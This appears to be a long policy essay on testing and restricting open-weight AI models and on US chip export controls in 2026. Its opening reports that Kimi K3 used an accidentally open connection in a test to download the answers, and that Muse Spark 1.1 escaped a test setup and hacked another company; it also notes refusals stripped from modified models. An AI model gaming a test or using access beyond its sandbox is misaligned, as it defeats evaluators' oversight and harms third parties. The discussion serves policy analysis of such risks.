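Two other models got out of their test environments that summer, one open and one closed at the time. The security firm Frontier Security accidentally left an internet connection open while testing K3's defensive skills with free software from AISI. K3 found the connection, downloaded the answers and read the solution without hacking anyone, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026).

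Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said K3's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model". This incident is poor evidence for that, because using an open connection to cheat takes little skill. The joint government tests, in which K3 attempted attacks without refusing, are much better evidence.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also reached the internet through a mistake in the test setup, but it did more damage. It changed the internal systems of the company it hacked, as Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Irregular, the contractor running the test, denied that this was a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" (The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). Irregular had its own reputation to protect, but it is fair to distinguish breaking out of a test environment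 from using internet access left open by mistake. Still, the model's hacking of another company is more worrying than how it got online.

In August, MacCarthy (2026) argued in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that Meta's plan to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, was no reason to test it less rigorously than 1.1. Meta published the weights in October. MacCarthy's argument is hard to dispute because a model's tendency to attack other systems doesn't depend on whether its developer later publishes the weights, and publishing them makes that tendency harder to correct.

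### Is testing pointless if users can remove the safeguards?

A common objection to testing open models is that the government would test a model with its safeguards on, while criminals would use a version without them. MacCarthy gives an example from Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a modified Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that its refusals were gone, but not that the answer would have worked.

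MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning and distillation. He is only partly right, because fine-tuning a closed model happens on the developer's machines, where the developer can watch for misuse, and distillation produces a different and often weaker model.

A better reply is that officials can test the model without its safeguards. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, training the model to misbehave before deciding whether to publish it. If a model isn't dangerous even then, removing its refusals later does little harm. If it is dangerous, the developer can still retrain it or keep the weights private. The objection is therefore a reason to test open models differently from closed ones, whose developers can keep safeguards in place. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) likewise expects open models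 to need their own safety rules.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured its open model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights. AISI still found the model as good as Mythos 5 at attacking networks. These findings could both be right, because an attacker can often get through a network using stolen passwords and badly configured systems rather than new exploits. Testing only exploit writing would therefore have missed the model's ability to attack networks.

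### Do open models help defenders more than attackers?

Open models can sometimes help attackers more than defenders, although their supporters often say that they help defenders more. For example, Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the repaired browser reaches users, so anyone can study the fix to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The defenders had already repaired the code, so all they could do was deliver the fix faster.

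Defenders have used AI on a larger scale. The organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But these organisations used Mythos Preview, whose weights Anthropic kept private, so their success shows that AI helps defenders but doesn't show that publishing weights helps them.

Open models do help defenders whom closed companies refuse or overcharge. On tasks that the closed Opus 4.6 and the open GLM-5.2 both solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus and an estimated $6.12 for GLM. The lower price makes regular security checks more affordable for a small company, although attackers pay less too.

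Whether open models help attackers or defenders more probably depends on how quickly defenders can act. Hugging Face needed hours to analyse an attack, a browser update can take days or weeks to reach everyone, and Anthropic warns that defending against a new virus would take years even in the best case. Neither side of the debate has shown that its claim holds for every kind of attack. Testing models for each kind of danger would be more useful than a general rule that assumes one side is right.

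### Are closed models single points of failure?

The July letter defending open weights warned against depending on a few closed models. The best example of that risk had come a month earlier, when Fable 5 went offline for 18 days. A company running an open model on its own computers would have kept working. AISI also considers it a benefit that a developer can't change or withdraw an open model once people are using it.

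That permanence has a drawback, because the developer can't repair the copies people already have. Fable 5's customers could also switch to an older Claude model or another company's model, so the failure of one closed model didn't leave them without AI.

The argument is still a good reason to want capable open models as a backup, but a weaker reason to exempt new ones from testing, because people can keep using existing models if testing delays the next one by a month.

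### Testing both kinds, and the cost to small developers

MacCarthy thinks developers should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level, whatever they decide to do with its weights. His position and Anthropic's proposal to test both open and closed models fit the evidence better than an exemption based only on how a developer distributes its model. Özcan and colleagues proposed something similar in 2025, which would allow wider release of a model if its developer could show that the model was safe.

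For now, testing only American open models would prevent little harm from hacking. K3.1 Pro is already public, and Amazon Ergo is about three months behind it in general ability, so publishing Ergo probably added little risk. Ergo's hacking skill might not match its general score, though. The conclusion would change if an American company published the strongest open model, or if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs. It could also be wrong for biological weapons, because none of these measures of delay covers them separately.

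The main objection to testing both open and closed models is that small developers could least afford it. Running the tests need not be expensive. At AISI's estimate of $46 for a full-length run with GLM-5.2, ten attempts at The Last Ones would cost about $460 in computing. Paying experts to build the tests and interpret the results costs more, but the government could do that work itself.

Delay is harder to avoid. Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, and a 30-day review would have made that 205. Amazon can withstand the delay, but a start-up that needs customers or investors might not be able to. Reviewing only models above a set level of ability would exempt most start-ups, since the strongest American open models come from companies such as Amazon and Meta.

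A threshold would not settle how to treat adapted models. Small companies often train someone else's open model a little further, and testing every such version would be a heavy burden for little benefit. But K3.1 Pro is an adapted version of K3, which was well below the best closed models at hacking in July. An exemption for all adapted models would have included K3.1 Pro. One option is to exempt only models whose extra training stays below a limit, like the one in the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule.

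## Could Washington restrict open weights, and what would follow?

Washington could probably stop an American company from publishing a model's weights if it changed one export rule and drafted the new one with the First Amendment in mind. It could do much less about Chinese weights, which now dominate open-weight AI. Measures against Chinese weights would mainly bind American companies, and most would barely affect users in other countries.

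### The published exclusion

Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations is the legal obstacle to restricting open weights. Unclassified technology or software counts as "published" once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, and posting it on a public website is enough. Published material falls outside the regulations, so BIS can't require a licence to send it anywhere, even to a company on the Entity List. The reasoning is that a licence protects nothing once a foreign adversary can find the same information in a library.

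The words "without restrictions" might matter for models with strict licences, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open. But those licences mostly limit how people use a model, not whether they can share it, and in the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS treated open weights as published.

Unpublished weights are subject to the regulations. BIS could therefore send an American developer the kind of letter it sent Anthropic in June, requiring a licence before any foreigner receives the weights. It is less clear whether the letter would prevent publication. The developer could argue that posting the weights frees them from the regulations at the same moment foreigners receive them. BIS could answer that posting a file for the whole world is itself an export. The wording favours the developer, because section 734.7 doesn't require the owner to have had permission to publish.

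A new rule would have a stronger legal basis, and section 734.7 already contains two precedents. It keeps some encryption software under control after publication, along with files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a gun. In the 1990s the regulations also counted posting encryption software online as an export unless the poster took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. BIS could write a similar exception for the weights of models above a set level of ability. The exclusion for published material is BIS's own regulation, and the Export Control Reform Act lets the agency change its regulations without the usual public comment.

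An export control on open weights would effectively ban publishing them, since a website open to everyone can't keep foreigners out. To comply, a developer would have to check who each user was, a step Just Security describes as "destroying the core of open access". The same article points out that export controls do little about misuse at home. An American criminal could still lawfully receive the weights.

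### Bernstein and the free-speech objection

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, because the law then classed encryption with weapons. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled for him, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the ruling two to one in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*.

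The panel reasoned that the First Amendment can protect source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. A rule that requires people to get official permission before they speak is a "prior restraint", which courts accept only with strict safeguards. Officials must apply clear standards and decide quickly, and rejected applicants must be able to get a prompt court ruling. The encryption rules failed this test because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export would harm national security, there was no deadline once a case reached the president, and no court could review a refusal.

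Weights fit the first part of this reasoning less well than Snuffle did, because programmers can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. The panel limited its ruling to source code and stressed that it did not consider all software expressive. But researchers do publish weights to communicate their results, and other researchers study them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. That is sensible because a deadline and a right to go to court would place little burden on the government and would make the system fairer even if judges decided that weights are not speech.

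*Bernstein* is also a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion later in 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before they did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, the Sixth Circuit similarly held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but it sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the rules.

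The government's most useful precedent is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. The government could make the same argument for a rule about models that break into networks. But the order in *Corley* came after a trial, whereas a licensing rule would stop publication before any judge reviewed the case.

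An American who wants to use a Chinese model might be able to invoke the First Amendment, even though a Chinese developer in China can't. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked the post office to deliver it. If weights count as speech, a ban on downloading Chinese models would face the same First Amendment objection.

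### One file, from Hangzhou to Ohio and Brazil

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open weights would look like and whether it could work. The answers depend largely on where the government tries to block the distribution of the weights.

Yunhe, an imaginary company in Hangzhou, publishes a model with as many parameters as Kimi K3. At half a byte per parameter, the file is 1.4 terabytes and takes about 16 hours to download over a 200-megabit connection. Yunhe uploads it to ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba, and to Hugging Face, an American company. An American cloud company and a small hosting firm in São Paulo each download a copy.

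The people who use the model rarely hold the file themselves, because running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). A machine-parts maker in Dayton, Ohio, pays the American cloud company for access, and a hospital in Recife, Brazil, pays the firm in São Paulo.

Putting Yunhe on the **Entity List** restricts only what others may send it. The parts maker and the hospital send it nothing, so both can keep using the model. Yunhe can even keep downloading American open models.

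If the listing made chips harder to get, it would affect Yunhe's next model more than its current one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a better chokepoint than the weights themselves. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) says that export controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods.

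In July, officials threatened Moonshot with Treasury sanctions, which would go further than a listing because they generally forbid Americans to deal with a company at all. Hugging Face would probably close Yunhe's account, but someone else could upload the same file, and ModelScope would still host it.

In September, Lawfare described talk in Washington of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Stout, who opposes export controls on models, thinks the firms that provide access to the models are often best positioned to act. There are also few large hosts to regulate.

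A hosting ban would immediately cut the parts maker in Dayton off from the model, since it can't afford the hardware to run the model itself. Hosting rules are therefore more effective against very large models than people often assume. It would be much harder to stop people from using a small model that runs on a laptop.

The hospital in Recife would keep its access because the firm in São Paulo has its own copy of the model and is outside American jurisdiction. If the hospital had rented the model from an American company's Brazilian data centre, it would have lost access, and other Brazilian customers would have learned to avoid American hosts. A criminal in Ohio could also use the model by opening an account with the São Paulo firm.

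A ban on hosting open-weight models would resemble Congress's 2024 law against TikTok, which barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app while a Chinese company controlled it. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, but it relied on the danger that China would obtain Americans' personal data through the app. An open-weight model on an American server need not send anything to China, so the government would have to justify a hosting ban based on what the model can do.

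The Commerce Department could try to ban American firms from using an open-weight model, under the supply-chain power it used against Chinese components in cars. Most large companies would obey, but officials would struggle to catch those that didn't, because a model running inside a company's own network leaves few outward signs.

The supply-chain power also has a legal weakness. It rests on the same emergency law as many Treasury sanctions, and that law exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok partly because of that exemption. Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a new law, but that law would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

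A ban would be harder to apply to adapted models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face in March. If a ban covered only Yunhe's own model, it would miss a copy that someone had trained a little further and renamed. Extending the ban to everything built from the model would cover products whose sellers may not know where their model came from. If a Brazilian company adapts Yunhe's model to summarise medical notes and sells the software to a clinic in Cleveland, the clinic could break the law without knowing it.

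The US government already applies a broad restriction to itself through its order against DeepSeek, which covers 102 civilian agencies (ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026)). The order won't show how hard it is to remove a model already in use, because no agency is publicly known to have used DeepSeek.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a Senate defence bill that would cover military use of models "substantially derived" from those of ten named Chinese developers, including by fine-tuning or distillation. Officials can detect fine-tuning by comparing two sets of weights. Distillation leaves no shared weights, so officials would have to rely on suppliers' training records. According to the newsletter, such rules would probably make government contractors wary of Chinese models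 even in their commercial work.

| Measure | Parts maker in Ohio | Hospital in Brazil | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to publish American weights | Keeps Yunhe's model; may lose future American ones | The same | Every foreign developer |
| Entity List | Keeps the model | Keeps the model | All existing copies |
| Duties on American hosts | Loses access unless it uses a foreign host | Keeps the model | Foreign hosts and private copies |
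| Ban on use by American firms | Must stop | Keeps the model | Secret use and disguised derivatives |

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* would instead require any model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the US market. This rule would have the same gaps, since the hospital would still be free to use a model that failed. But it would exclude models for being dangerous, whatever their origin, and a developer could gain access by making its model safer. American hosts could enforce the rule by refusing to run untested models.

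### Beijing's own controls

China could stop Yunhe's file before it left Hangzhou. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government can prevent companies from releasing weights, and infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that the government considered their risks acceptable.

In the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry talked with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. The talks covered both closed and open models (Fortune (2026)), including some that the companies had not yet released (The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*). In a speech on July 17, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster reads this as a tension that Beijing has not resolved.

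On October 16 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Exporters had to start registering certain transfers the same day, although the public had until November 15 to comment.

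*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises further details from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's most sensitive data. It also sets thresholds for large models at 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the global top ten. The Biden administration used the same number of operations in its control on closed weights. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the Chinese parameter threshold.

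China's draft exempts foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app, even if the model is restricted. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), Beijing wants more oversight when the underlying technology goes abroad. Washington did nearly the reverse in 2026, restricting access to two hosted models but not the publication of weights. The Chinese approach is better suited to preventing irreversible releases.

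Beijing can use the new registration system to refuse a release, but so far it has used the system lightly. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by October 22, less than a week after the proposal, and the CCTV-linked account said they could now release models openly and license them overseas. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

Webster thinks hacking might change Beijing's mind. He thinks political dissent is unlikely to, because China already monitors its internet closely enough to trace anyone who used a model to organise a protest. He wrote this in August, before K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in British hacking tests. Anyone can now use K3.1 Pro to attack Chinese networks too, and the commerce ministry cited malicious software as one reason for its proposal.

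### The search for models that nobody can switch off

The shutdown of Anthropic's two models on June 12 gave countries that depend on American models their own reason to worry. Within two days, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. Japan's Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents all three as responses to American policy and argues that the shutdown caused a loss of trust that will be hard to repair.

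The advertising was probably a response, but a frontier model takes much longer than a day to train. Demand for Chinese models was also rising well before June. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. Developers there can switch easily and care a great deal about price, so the figure is weak evidence of demand from hospitals or ministries. The shutdown gave those more cautious customers a reason to consider the Chinese models that developers had already chosen for their price.

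Governments were also seeking independence. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes "AI sovereignty", a country's control over how it builds, deploys and governs AI, as a once-niche concern that is now a widely shared priority. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are language models, and developers have disclosed how they built 40 of them. Of those 40, 23 rely at least partly on an existing open-weight model, and 17 were built from scratch.

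Many of these projects would therefore suffer if developers stopped releasing new open weights. They could keep the weights they had, but they would fall further behind each year. The Washington think tank CNAS considered this prospect in October in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. American restrictions alone would not stop these releases. Another Just Security article argues that shutting down American open models would push the rest of the world toward Chinese ones. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think already build on Qwen.

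Those countries are not fully independent either. CFG, a European think tank, warns that adopting Chinese open models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". This dependency is milder than relying on a hosted service because Beijing can't switch off the current model, though it can withhold the next one. But a country that adapts a foreign model inherits any flaws or political slant it has, and may not find them all.

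### Trading legal protection for open releases

The conservative Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes competing with Chinese open models instead of restricting them. The paper, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, starts from a request by the leading American laboratories. The laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models.

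Gupta, Fuller and Speer would grant this "safe harbour" only to laboratories that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. They attribute the popularity of Chinese models partly to American companies' irregular releases, which leave developers unable to plan. They also expect regular releases to keep prices low, because any company with servers can sell access to an open-weight model.

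The proposal would add the test before publication that the August framework leaves out, but only for laboratories that want the legal protection. Its success would depend on the schedule. If open models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, a laboratory that published each model a year late would offer developers something weaker than the Chinese models already available. A laboratory that published after three months would give away a product it was still selling, and would give Chinese rivals the weights, which are worth more than anything they could get through distillation.

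Foreign customers would gain the most from a short delay. The hospital in Recife could run an American model on a Brazilian server, and Washington could not switch it off, just as Beijing cannot switch off Yunhe's model.

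## Why restrict models while selling chips?

In June 2026 the US government required a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5. Since January it had been willing to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip that can train a rival to Fable 5. Officials restricted the model because they feared people would misuse it immediately. They allowed the chip sales because they hoped to keep China dependent on American hardware, and the government took a share of the revenue from the sales. By December the chip policy was much stricter, partly because of a scandal at Nvidia, but H200 sales were still legal with a licence.

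### From the first controls to the H200

The Biden administration began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A year after the first rules, BIS restricted the H800 too. It based the new limits mainly on "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, to stay under the limits.

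The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In December Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. He had discussed chip purchases with President Xi Jinping at a summit in October, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

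The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20, so this was a much larger concession than the one in July. Trump called the 25 percent payment a tariff. Nvidia has the chips made in Taiwan, and the arrangement sent them through the United States so that the government could collect the money when they arrived. They were probably sent this way because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

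In January 2026 BIS put the policy into a rule. The agency now considers applications to sell the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China case by case, subject to conditions on security and supply. It still presumes it will refuse applications for more powerful chips such as Blackwell.

### Why few H200s reached China

Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. Beijing then restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to Reuters's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On July 14, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler defended the Anthropic letter in Congress and testified that there had been only "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

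China let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Kessler had pressed his staff at the US Commerce Department to speed up approvals, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

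Trump and Xi met again on September 24, in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also extended their trade truce by two months, into January, but left technology restrictions to later talks (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*, 2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but most H200s still hadn't reached the companies that wanted them. Reuters reported in early November that about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion buys only 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Nvidia may have sold much of the stock at other times or through dealers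 elsewhere.

On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before, and the board brought him back 11 days later.

### Smuggling and rented chips

Chinese developers could also get American chips illegally. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The exact number of smuggled chips is unknown, but the think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had entered China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

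House Democrats suspect that the Commerce Department has not looked closely enough at chip diversion. They have asked for records on the Megaspeed case, an investigation in Singapore into the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips, and want to know whether officials mishandled it (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them, because a Chinese company could train a model on Blackwell chips in Malaysia without importing anything. BIS had long told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is barred from selling to China. It doesn't describe the signs, so the claim is hard to check. Dan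 Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, thinks the training may have taken place in data centres outside China.

Judging by revenue, the foreign data centres seem to have mattered more than the widely publicised H200 sales. At their autumn rate, those sales would have brought Nvidia just under $10 billion a year. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that new rules on foreign data centres could cost the company between $44 billion and $62 billion next year. That forecast overstates Chinese use, because it includes customers with no connection to China who will now also need licences, but even half of the low estimate would be more than twice the H200 sales.

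### The November rule

BIS published those rules on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers data centres that serve foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. If a data centre already owns the chips and takes on Chinese customers later, that change of use also requires a licence.

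"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million (about 760 H200s), counted across all the data centres an operator has linked together. Data centres that were already above the limit must get a licence for these customers within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is a company based in the United States. BIS cited the risk that buyers there would divert chips to China.

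The November rule is a legally sounder way to control remote access than the June letter Commerce used against Anthropic. The letter treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export, which contradicted BIS's earlier guidance. The rule applies to shipping or transferring chips, which export law clearly covers, and makes the licence depend on who will use them. It may leave a gap, because chips that stay in the United States are never exported. Morrison Foerster also thinks BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

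BIS tightened its control over the hardware used to train models in the same rule that formally removed the Biden administration's listed control on the weights of closed models. Commerce had stopped enforcing that control on weights in 2025.

The Huang scandal at Nvidia affected at least the rule's timing. The Wall Street Journal called the rule the latest sign of the scandal's influence on policy, but also "long-awaited" (Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports*, 2026), so work on it had probably begun before the scandal. Commerce may have had little to do with drafting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule, unusually for an agency's own regulation, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

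### What China may buy, and what Congress may change

| What a Chinese company wants | US position in early December 2026 | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell or newer chips | Licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse | Smuggling and rented chips abroad |
| H200 and similar chips | Licence, decided case by case | Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200; Beijing withholds approval for large imports |
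| Large-scale use of American chips abroad | Licence above a TPP of 12 million | Existing services have until February 17 |

Congress is close to putting part of this into law. Republican Senator Jim Banks got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two related bills to the final version. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years.

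- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, and would require American permission to service restricted machines in China.

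Even if all three bills become law, BIS could still license H200s. The bills would mainly limit the president's freedom to bargain. In 2025 Trump could offer Xi better chips because only his administration's own policy restricted their sale.

### How many chips a model needs

Access to chips limits both open and closed models, because developers must train either kind before releasing it. An H200 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but it spends much of a large training run waiting for data. If each chip averages 40 percent of its maximum speed, 10,000 of them do 4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order and in China's proposed export controls, would take about 290 days.

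| H200s | Example | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 760 | Limit for Chinese customers in the November rule | More than 10 years |
| 10,000 | What several Chinese companies had obtained | 290 days |
| 100,000 | Reported maximum licence for one company | 29 days |
| 600,000 | Stock in Hong Kong | 5 days |

The bottom row is unrealistic, since nobody could easily run 600,000 chips as one machine, but it shows roughly how much computing power was in storage. The top row shows how strict the November limit is for training. A Chinese company would have to combine many separate data centres to train a frontier model without a licence.

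A model can come close to the frontier with fewer than 10^26 training operations. Training a model takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter it uses. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, about twice what the company reported for Kimi K2, the main run took about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. Ten thousand H200s could do that in 54 days. Experiments, later training and failed runs would add a great deal to this estimate.

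Distillation reduces the later part of the work. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Chinese laboratories allegedly collected from Claude contained 5,000 tokens, training a model of K3's size on all of them would take 10,000 H200s about three and a half hours. Without those exchanges, a laboratory would have to produce equally good examples by having its own model attempt difficult problems repeatedly and keeping the successes, which can take an enormous amount of computing. But distillation does not replace the 54 days, because a model must already be capable before it can learn much from a better one.

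Running the model also requires chips. K3's weights occupy about 1.4 terabytes in compressed form, and an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least ten chips just to hold the weights. Processing each token takes about two operations per active parameter. If a million programmers each had an agent that read and wrote a million tokens a day, K3 would need about 6,000 H200s at 40 percent utilization. Utilization is usually lower when generating text, so the actual number would probably be higher.

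Chip controls can therefore hold back a country that wants to use AI across its whole economy or army, even after the weights are public. They do little to stop a criminal group, which can rent two servers with eight chips each.

### What Washington can take back

The US government got Fable 5 switched off within hours, but a chip in a Chinese data centre keeps working for years regardless of US policy. If the chip's owner uses it to train a model and publishes the weights, they can't be recalled.

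A Chinese company has already used chips sold within US export limits to train an open-weight model. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to fit the 2022 limits. BIS stopped H800 sales in October 2023, but DeepSeek kept the chips it had. It published V3's weights in December 2024 and built R1 from that model a few weeks later.

The government has some excuse for treating the two differently. A hacker could have used Fable 5 the evening it was released, whereas using chips to produce a finished model takes many months, which gave officials time to reconsider the sales. But a decision that is harder to reverse should require better evidence in advance, so the H200 decision deserved more caution than the release of Fable 5.

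Restricting both models and chips does more than restricting either alone. If Chinese laboratories lose access to American models but can buy chips, they can use the chips to do the work that distillation would have saved them. If they can't buy chips but keep their accounts on American models, they can use distillation to get more out of the chips they have. Restricting both doesn't require anything as broad as the June letter, though, since only bulk customers matter for distillation.

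Chip licences also give Washington some influence over foreign companies that host open models. A US ban on hosting Chinese weights would not apply to a firm in São Paulo, but since November the firm's supplier has needed a licence to send it advanced chips. BIS can attach conditions to licences, which could in principle bar the firm from running certain models. Doing so would give Brazil another reason to buy Chinese hardware when it can.

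Model and chip controls work against each other when restricting American models drives foreign customers to Chinese ones. Those customers give Chinese developers revenue and a reason to obtain more chips. This is an argument for restricting hosted models narrowly, but it applies less to chips because Nvidia's have few substitutes, whereas a country can replace a hosted model in a day.

### Amodei's case for strict limits

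Amodei's proposal to sell China neither powerful chips nor chip-making equipment is based on scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data. He reasons that because China makes few advanced chips, it can't build more powerful models than the United States can unless it gets American chips. In Anthropic's July statement, he called chip controls the "most efficient and direct way" to prevent an authoritarian government from taking the lead.

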